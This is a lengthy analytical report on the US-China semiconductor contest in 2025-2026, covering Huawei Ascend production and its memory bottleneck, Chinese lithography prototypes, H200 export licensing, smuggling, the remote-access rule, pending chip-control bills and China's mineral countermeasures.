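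China's stock of machines will last longer. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, and every advanced chip it makes still depends on ASML machines. Chinese factories have hired independent engineers and bought used parts to keep older machines working in case they lose ASML's help. They can still import some immersion machines with a Dutch licence. China accounted for roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*).

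### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes, so the available figures are a mixture of estimates and reported plans.

| Year | Ascend chips | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate of shipments |
| 2025 | 805,000 | SemiAnalysis's projection of shipments |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI's estimate of production |
| 2026 | About 600,000, counting only the 910C | Huawei's plan, as Bloomberg reported it in 2025 |
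| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI's median estimate of production |

IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) relays the Bloomberg report, which also said Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies across all Ascend models. At two dies per chip, that is enough for 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's later estimate. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports the higher number.

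Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of the H100 and more than three times that of the H20. Its better version, the 950DT, reads 4 terabytes a second from memory, slightly more than the H100.

By this measure the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C does almost 80% as much as an H100, while a 950 does about 50%. Huawei reduced each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks the reason was yield. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%, which is Epoch AI's assumption, then at the same defect rate:

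665 mm² die: 0.70^(665/137) = 18%

400 mm² die: 0.70^(400/137) = 35%

Each wafer also has room for about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies. Huawei would therefore get more than three times as many working dies, or about twice the area of working silicon, from the same wafer. A weaker chip was probably the better choice for a company with limited access to advanced factories.

Nvidia's B300, which was on sale at the same time, is 6.75 times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit calculations. Assuming a B300 costs $40,000 and a 950DT costs $20,000, Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chip gives only about 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, and the same memory speed per dollar. The 950DT might therefore compete well at running models, where memory speed often matters most.

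Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 and its next system will link up to 8,192. In September 2026 Huawei said customers had installed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each system had 384 chips, the total was more than 384,000 chips.

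Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the 8,192 chips will work together. Any two chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, but in Huawei's larger system, data between distant chips passes through shared connections that may be congested.

All these comparisons use the manufacturers' specifications. Evidence from actual use is scarce and less favorable to Huawei. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's. Huawei's software is newer than Nvidia's, so its chips probably do less useful work than their specifications suggest, although Chinese developers who have to use them will help find the faults.

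### The shortage of memory

SMIC seems to have enough capacity for many more Ascend chips than Huawei can finish. SemiAnalysis thought that Ascend production needed at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. At the yield in the example above, those wafers would provide roughly a million working 400 mm² dies a month, enough for half a million two-die chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.5 million in all of 2026. Even if the assumed yield is far too high, the shortage must be in something other than SMIC's wafer capacity.

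It is mostly in HBM. The December 2024 rules had cut Huawei off from legal supplies of foreign HBM for its own chips, and Chinese companies were only beginning to make it. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's mix of chips for 2026 from the memory Huawei could get. The last column below converts Epoch AI's figures into H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Number | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
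| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

On these figures, 43% of Huawei's computing power in 2026 depends on foreign memory, and chips with Chinese HBM provide 14%. The largest group of chips uses no HBM. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes of data a second, less than half the speed of the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of running a model, when the chip processes the user's request and does more calculation for each piece of data it reads than in later stages.

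China's main hope for HBM is CXMT, with a smaller company, XMC, some way behind. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this will rise to 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend chip. Huawei will have to share the memory with other Chinese chip designers.

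Zhang (2026) reports in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* that CXMT's revenue was $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. CXMT credited extra capacity, faster progress at its factories and higher prices during a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory. The shortage could slow CXMT's move to HBM, because the company can earn good money from simpler products.

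### Total computing output

Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia makes 23 million. Nvidia produces about four times as many chips, 5.9 million to Huawei's 1.5 million, and its chips are on average more than six times as powerful. Even at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its output is 6% of Nvidia's.

Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but needed the same scarce memory and SMIC wafers as Huawei. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing output at about 80%. If this is right, all Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. China's output is an even smaller percentage of the American total, because Google, Amazon and AMD also design AI chips.

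Without the foreign memory, Huawei's output in 2026 would fall from 880,000 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's. If Huawei made only chips with Chinese HBM, the kind of memory that top AI chips use, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's. The 880,000 figure measures how much computing power China is adding, while the 0.5% figure is closer to what it could do alone with HBM.

### Etching tools and the first Chinese DUV machines

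China has replaced foreign chipmaking equipment much faster for some manufacturing steps than for others. Domestic companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Their share was above 40% for etching and for depositing thin films, 25% for measuring equipment and 18% for lithography. Most of the domestic lithography machines were for packaging or older kinds of chips.

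Naura, a Chinese company that makes etching and deposition tools, became the world's fifth-largest chip equipment maker by sales in 2025. New factory capacity in China must now use at least 50% domestic equipment, which guarantees companies like Naura a market. But shares of spending don't measure whether the tools are good enough for the most advanced chips. In March 2026 the heads of several leading Chinese firms, including Naura, called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

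Lithography has been the hardest step to replace. SMEE, the state-backed company that has worked on it since 2002, has never sold its 90 nm machine in significant numbers. In December 2025 it won a government contract for a simpler machine that aligns patterns to within 15 nm, but the finest wires in a 7 nm chip are only about 20 nm apart. Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei, moved faster and had an immersion DUV machine in testing at SMIC by September 2025.

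In July 2026, The Information reported that a state-owned company had begun producing immersion machines and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which had taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. ASML sells about 130 immersion machines a year. Even if Aishengna meets its plan, it will have built about 25 machines by the end of 2027, roughly a seventh of the number of DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024.

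The Chinese machine reportedly prints patterns for 28 nm chips in one exposure and could reach 7 nm through multiple patterning. Nobody has published how fast or accurate it is. Reuters' source said the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's models. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase pointed out that building a few machines is different from building ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, the first buyers, plan to test the machines on their production lines before relying on them.

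The machines also contain foreign parts. Many critical components come from Japan. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, China can't count on buying more of these lenses openly, and production will depend on the lenses Yuliangsheng can find until a Chinese company learns to make them.

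The same report says Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories. Access to factories could matter as much as the money. Chinese chipmakers have avoided domestic machines because ASML's produced more working chips, so domestic engineers had few chances to find and fix faults. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the bank Bernstein, describes Huawei as the project manager for this effort.

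### The EUV prototype and a way round it

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, finished in early 2025, produced EUV light but had not exposed a wafer. The government's target was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 3,000 researchers are working on the programme, which Reuters called China's "Manhattan Project".

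The prototype reportedly contains parts from old ASML machines and other parts that intermediaries bought second-hand. According to the AI Futures Project, about 100 recent graduates take components apart to learn how to copy them. People working on the prototype said they could hardly have built it without former ASML employees. The team is gaining both equipment and knowledge, as Soviet scientists did when they dismantled Auer's factory at Oranienburg. Salvaged parts can be enough to build one machine in a laboratory, but a chip industry needs dozens of machines and a steady supply of new parts.

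Brightness is one of the main difficulties, because a dim source takes longer to expose each wafer. ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts of EUV light. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts. Another team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, turns 3.42% of its laser's power into EUV light, while a commercial machine would need roughly 5.5%.

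A startup called Langdao Silex exhibited another EUV light source in Shanghai in the autumn of 2026 but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of over 15 watts and expects to bring it to market in three to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its 1,000-watt laser converts just over 2% of its power into EUV light, which makes about 20 watts at the point where the light is created. The 15-watt figure therefore probably leaves out much of the loss at the mirrors on the way to the wafer. ASML's 600 watts are measured after the mirror that collects the light, so the real gap is probably wider than 40 to 1.

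On 7 October 2026, *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Russian news report, quoted the Huawei executive Richard Yu as confirming that China was developing EUV machines, but he gave no date. He said Huawei hoped to improve its chips in the meantime, mainly by shortening the distances signals travel.

One such method, which Huawei calls LogicFolding, stacks two layers of transistors. Huawei says the method increased the transistor density of its Kirin 9050 phone processor by 53.5% and that it is already mass-producing the chip. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. SMIC still makes the layers with its DUV machines, so stacking adds transistors without making each one smaller or more efficient.

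Stacking is much harder for AI chips than for phone chips. Both layers have to work, so if 70% of small phone dies are good, 49% of pairs will be. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies would be good, and under 2% of pairs. An AI chip also gives off far more heat. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack denser layers. But the export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers, and China has long experience in packaging chips.

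### Estimates of when China will catch up

Forecasts for Chinese lithography differ by more than a decade, partly because they predict different events.

| Who and when | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target, as Reuters reported it in 2025 | – | Working chips by 2028 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production between 2028 and 2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
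| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale 7 nm chip production between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale 5 nm chip production between 2037 and 2044 |

The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on how long the same work took ASML. It judges that Yuliangsheng's 2025 DUV prototype was at about the level ASML had reached in 2007. ASML sold a machine capable of 7 nm in 2015, 8 years after that, and TSMC used such machines for commercial 7 nm production in 2018, after 11 years. Adding 8 or 11 years to 2025 gives 2033 or 2036. The wider range in the table comes from a second method, which compares the history of the whole industry in each place.

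The result depends heavily on the starting level. UBS thinks Chinese lithography is at about the stage ASML reached in 2004, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) puts the prototypes at an early-2010s level. Counting from 2026, the same method gives 2037 to 2040 for a starting level of 2004, but 2030 to 2033 for 2011.

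UBS nevertheless expects high-volume DUV production in only two to five years, as TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports. UBS must either think China will move much faster than ASML did or be counting less capable machines. Both are possible. A machine for 28 nm chips would be useful to Chinese factories long before one that could make 7 nm chips cheaply was ready.

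China has some advantages that could make it faster than ASML was. It knows which approaches worked, for instance that tin makes a better EUV source than xenon, and the state will pay for parts that no private company would develop for such a small market. But its suppliers are weaker. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the light-sensitive chemicals the country uses for some kinds of DUV lithography, and they have barely started on those for EUV. The AI Futures Project's dates are a reasonable starting point, although the production that began a month after it published them suggests the DUV date may be somewhat too late.

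Opinions about AI chips differ just as widely. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, disputed this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Both had a stake in the answer, since Huang wanted permission to sell chips in China and McGuire wanted to keep the controls. In his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that a country needs both good chips and very large numbers of them. According to TrendForce's *U.S. Council*, the analysis found that Nvidia's lead over Huawei could grow to 17 times by late 2027.

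Epoch AI estimates a similar gap of 17.5 times between the best single chips in 2027. It seems to be comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950, because it expected the next Huawei chip, the 960, only at the end of that year. In September 2026 Huawei said the 960 would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, with twice the 950's performance. If it is, the gap will be about 9 times, which is half Epoch's estimate but still wider than the 6.75 times of 2026.

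China's chip output can grow quickly and still fall further behind Nvidia's in absolute terms. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would increase its output from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028, while Nvidia would go from 23 million to nearly 100 million. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would fall from 73 times to 11 times over that period, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would rise from 2.7 times to 9 times, giving Huawei a second large problem besides memory.

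Epoch AI also worked out a more optimistic case for China, in which the country's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The top of that range is more than half of what Nvidia was making in 2026, but at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

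## Licensed sales, smuggling and counter-controls, 2025 and 2026

By 11 May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of 879,868 AI chips to buyers in China, according to congressional records summarised in Head Topics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026). Each chip had at least the processing power of Nvidia's H100, and their combined processing power roughly matched that of all the chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make that year. China still could not produce such chips in quantity. The US government had become willing to sell them, but the Chinese government then kept most of the approved chips out of the country.

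### The diffusion rule and the H20

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing of advanced AI chips to the whole world. Close allies could have bought the chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on their purchases, and China would have stayed under the existing ban. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some AI models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule.

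In May 2025, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says exporters were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied, because some of them restated older guidance.

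US policy on the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for China, changed twice in 2025. In April the government began requiring a licence to sell the chip, which stopped sales and led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July officials promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and had questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in it. Nvidia had once expected to sell $12 billion worth in a year, but it sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

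### Licences for the H200

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the H100's processing power and faster memory. The Commerce Department published its rule on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Officials had normally refused such sales but would now decide them case by case.

The rule applies to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. Officials seem to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to include them.

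Sellers had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of each model to China could not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely, and the seller had to give the government a list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A sample from every shipment had to be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

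This last condition also helped the government collect money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips from Taiwan had to enter the United States before going on to China, and the government charged a 25% import tariff on them.

The 50% cap would probably have become tighter over time. American customers were moving to newer Nvidia chips, so American sales of the H200 would eventually stop growing, and so would the number Nvidia could send to China.

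The rule left in place the controls on Chinese companies' data centres outside China. The bureau rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, more than it approved for China. This is hard to explain on security grounds, because American officials have a better chance of inspecting a data centre in Malaysia, or cutting off its supplies, than one in China.

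| Stage | Chips | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers requested licences for | 3,444,160 | By 11 May 2026 |
| US government approved | 879,868 | By 11 May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese permission | About 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Several large Chinese internet companies received | About 10,000 each | Months before November 2026 |

Tencent received approval for 150,000 chips. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 and received approval for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. More than 30% of the approved chips were for four companies now on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military. Only Tencent was on the list when officials approved the sales, and the list does not ban exports.

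Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he was counting both the mainland and Hong Kong. His statement fits the other evidence, but it describes deliveries, not what his bureau had been willing to allow. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

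### Chips stuck in Hong Kong

The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent reached the mainland in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing controls what crosses from Hong Kong to the mainland. A company could therefore satisfy its American licence and still be unable to bring the chips into the mainland.

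Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales* (2026) repeats a Reuters figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China under these licences in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or 2.2% of its data centre revenue. The share was under 1% in the previous quarter, so sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.5 billion. If that sum had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost under $6,000, about half the price of the much weaker H20. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold.

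On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET said China had already refused most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

### Whether to sell

Kessler argued in January that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales for months, saying that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers write programs for Nvidia's chips, they will find it harder to switch to Huawei's, and their money will pay for American research.

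In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues that tighter chip controls would have the same effect as the satellite controls he voted for in 1998. Those controls put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to keep rocket technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

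Republicans such as Senator Jim Banks and Democrats such as Senator Elizabeth Warren oppose the sales. They argue mainly that Chinese AI developers lack computing power, so every chip sold reduces the American lead. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but it has about twice the processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950. The comparison with the Ascend matters more to a Chinese developer, because that is the chip it could buy instead.

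Opponents of the sales have the better argument for 2026. Huawei's supply of fast memory limits its output, so it would probably have sold every chip it could finish even if Nvidia had delivered all 880,000. China would then have had about twice as much new computing power and almost the same domestic chip industry. The case for selling becomes stronger if Huawei's output catches up with demand, because each Nvidia sale might then replace a Huawei one.

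The financial argument is weaker still. Losing China would not have left Nvidia short of money for research. Its sales under these licences were about 2% of its data centre revenue, and Kress said there was a backlog of demand for its newer chips.

Beijing's behaviour complicates both sides' arguments. It turned away chips that Chinese companies had requested in the millions, which suggests that it took the risk of dependence on Nvidia seriously. But as long as Beijing keeps the chips out, American companies cannot use them to make China dependent.

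### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a precise count of smuggled chips, because people outside the trade can observe little of it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Prosecutions establish only a minimum for the amount of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case in which a smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $160 million is about 5,300 chips.

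Investigators have also looked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. In October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive with a close relationship to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied for him. Huang has told Congress that he did not believe the former executive was a spy.

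On 1 December Huang answered questions from two House committees for nearly 12 hours behind closed doors. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of them, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied. Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's, according to Meeks's account in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that Huang did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling to the company. The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, and the committees had not yet published the transcript.

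### Renting chips abroad

American export controls covered the movement of goods, so for years Chinese firms could use chips over the internet, without smuggling them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US government restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release (BIS, 2026).

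Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit applies anywhere in the world and also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. In terms of Nvidia's chips, it works out as:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 H100s or H200s

One or two of Nvidia's latest 72-chip racks would reach the threshold. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips, so the rule also covers far smaller clusters.

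The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. It can also apply to chips already installed, if the operator later rents them to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat missing information as a warning sign. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

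The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports the sale. The government's stated reason is that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

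Renting was probably a much larger source of computing power for China than licensed sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. At the rate of their best quarter, Nvidia's licensed sales to China would have come to less than $10 billion a year. Kress expected no loss of revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Even if she was right, Jefferies may not have overestimated how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

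### Three bills on chips and tools

By early December 2026 Congress was close to writing tighter controls into law. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that leaders in both houses had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The last lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Both houses still had to pass the final text.

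For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Trump has repeatedly said he opposes selling Blackwell chips to China, so the block would mainly stop him or his officials from reversing that position. The act would also restrict remote access.

The Match Act concerns chipmaking tools. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then, if necessary, extend American controls to foreign toolmakers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Earlier drafts would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines in China. The version in the defence bill lets them apply for American permission instead. The change matters because China's advanced chip production still depends on ASML machines that need maintenance.

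The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way of checking that exported AI chips have not gone to China. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time puts a limit on the chip's distance:

greatest distance = reply time × speed of light / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative, since a poor connection could also cause it. The check locates the chip, not its user, so it wouldn't stop someone from renting the chip and using it remotely.

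The department could also accept periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, read the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, she points out that it did not require inspections to be random or at short notice, so a data centre could prepare for them. That version also gave the department up to a year to act.

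The Semiconductor Industry Association has called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But around the time of Huang's hearings, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, which can report a chip's location for US government audits. This makes the industry's objection much harder to defend, at least for customers who cooperate.

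### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China answered the American controls by restricting exports of minerals in which it has a similarly strong position. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, in response to the new American rules on memory and tools, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite.

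| Material | China's share | Some uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary low-purity production | Power and radio chips, LEDs |
| Germanium | Largest producer, share not given | Infrared lenses, fibre optics |
| Natural graphite | About 80% of production | Batteries |
| Antimony | 36% of mine production | Ammunition, flame retardants |
| Rare earths | 91% of refining, 94% of magnets | Motors, including those in chipmaking machines |

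The figures for the first four are US Geological Survey estimates for 2025, reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The rare-earth shares are from Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026), which cites no source for them.

AI processors are made of silicon and contain little of these materials, but the chip supply chain depends on them indirectly. Lithography machines use rare-earth magnets in the motors that position the wafer, and data centres use optical fibre and power chips. A shortage would therefore slow the building of machines and data centres before it stopped a factory from making processors. It would harm carmakers and weapons manufacturers sooner, which gave China most of its leverage.

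In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. Shortages of magnets soon stopped some car production lines abroad. In October China added more rare earths and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. This requirement resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China would review applications connected with advanced chips individually.

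Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. He and President Xi Jinping then reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the October controls and the December 2024 ban for a year. It kept its licensing requirement for the first seven rare earths and its ban on exports to American military users.

### What Washington gave up

The clearest American concession after the Busan meeting was to suspend for a year a rule that had extended the Entity List of restricted organisations. The Commerce Department had issued the rule at the end of September 2025 to cover any company at least half owned by listed organisations. China's October controls followed ten days later.

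The United States had made a similar trade earlier in 2025. In May the Commerce Department stopped American companies from selling chip design software to China. In early July it let them resume, after talks in which China agreed to approve more rare-earth exports. When H20 sales returned later that month, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the decision to allow them was part of the agreement on magnets.

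The H200 decision is harder to attribute. It came about six weeks after Busan, but Huang had been lobbying for it, and the government gained a quarter of the value of each sale. The mineral controls may have helped by making Washington less willing to risk another fight.

China did not gain access to EUV machines or Blackwell chips this way, nor did its minerals stop the United States from issuing the remote-access rule just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. China's Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. Five days after the meeting, the ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban.

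Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains this restraint in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. She thinks Trump is Xi's "best option" for stopping further export controls, because the newest ones came from other parts of the administration. If China brought back its rare-earth controls, it would break the truce and probably lose Trump's help.

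China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony only until 27 January 2027, and the pause on the October rare-earth controls ends on 10 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China had suspended only the restrictions specific to the United States and had kept its wider system of export licences. When the two suspensions are due to expire, the Democrats will control both houses of Congress, and Meeks has promised more public hearings on Nvidia's chips.

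## Whether chip chokepoints will last longer than the ore monopoly

The ban on selling EUV machines to China has already lasted longer than the ore monopoly did. The Combined Development Trust was five years old when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. By December 2026 the Dutch government had blocked sales of EUV machines to China for more than seven years, and China's own prototype EUV machine had still not printed a chip.

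It is uncertain how much longer the ban will hold. The main reason to expect it to last is that machines differ from ore. It may not, mainly because China is a much stronger opponent than the Soviet Union was in 1945, and because the ban depends on governments and companies continuing to refuse to sell.

### Finding ore and learning to build a machine

The main argument for durability has three premises:

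1. Anyone who controls the land and has enough workers can mine a uranium deposit.
2. Only firms that have learned to make its parts can build an EUV machine, and those firms are in countries that apply the controls.
3. Learning to make the parts takes much longer than opening a mine.

Saxony's mines support the argument's assumption about ore. Output there rose about sixtyfold between 1946 and 1950, mainly because the Soviet Union sent more people underground. Lithography has progressed much more slowly, as SMEE's two decades of work show, and extra workers are little help in polishing the mirrors of an EUV machine. According to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, such a machine has over 100,000 parts and costs $150 million to $400 million.

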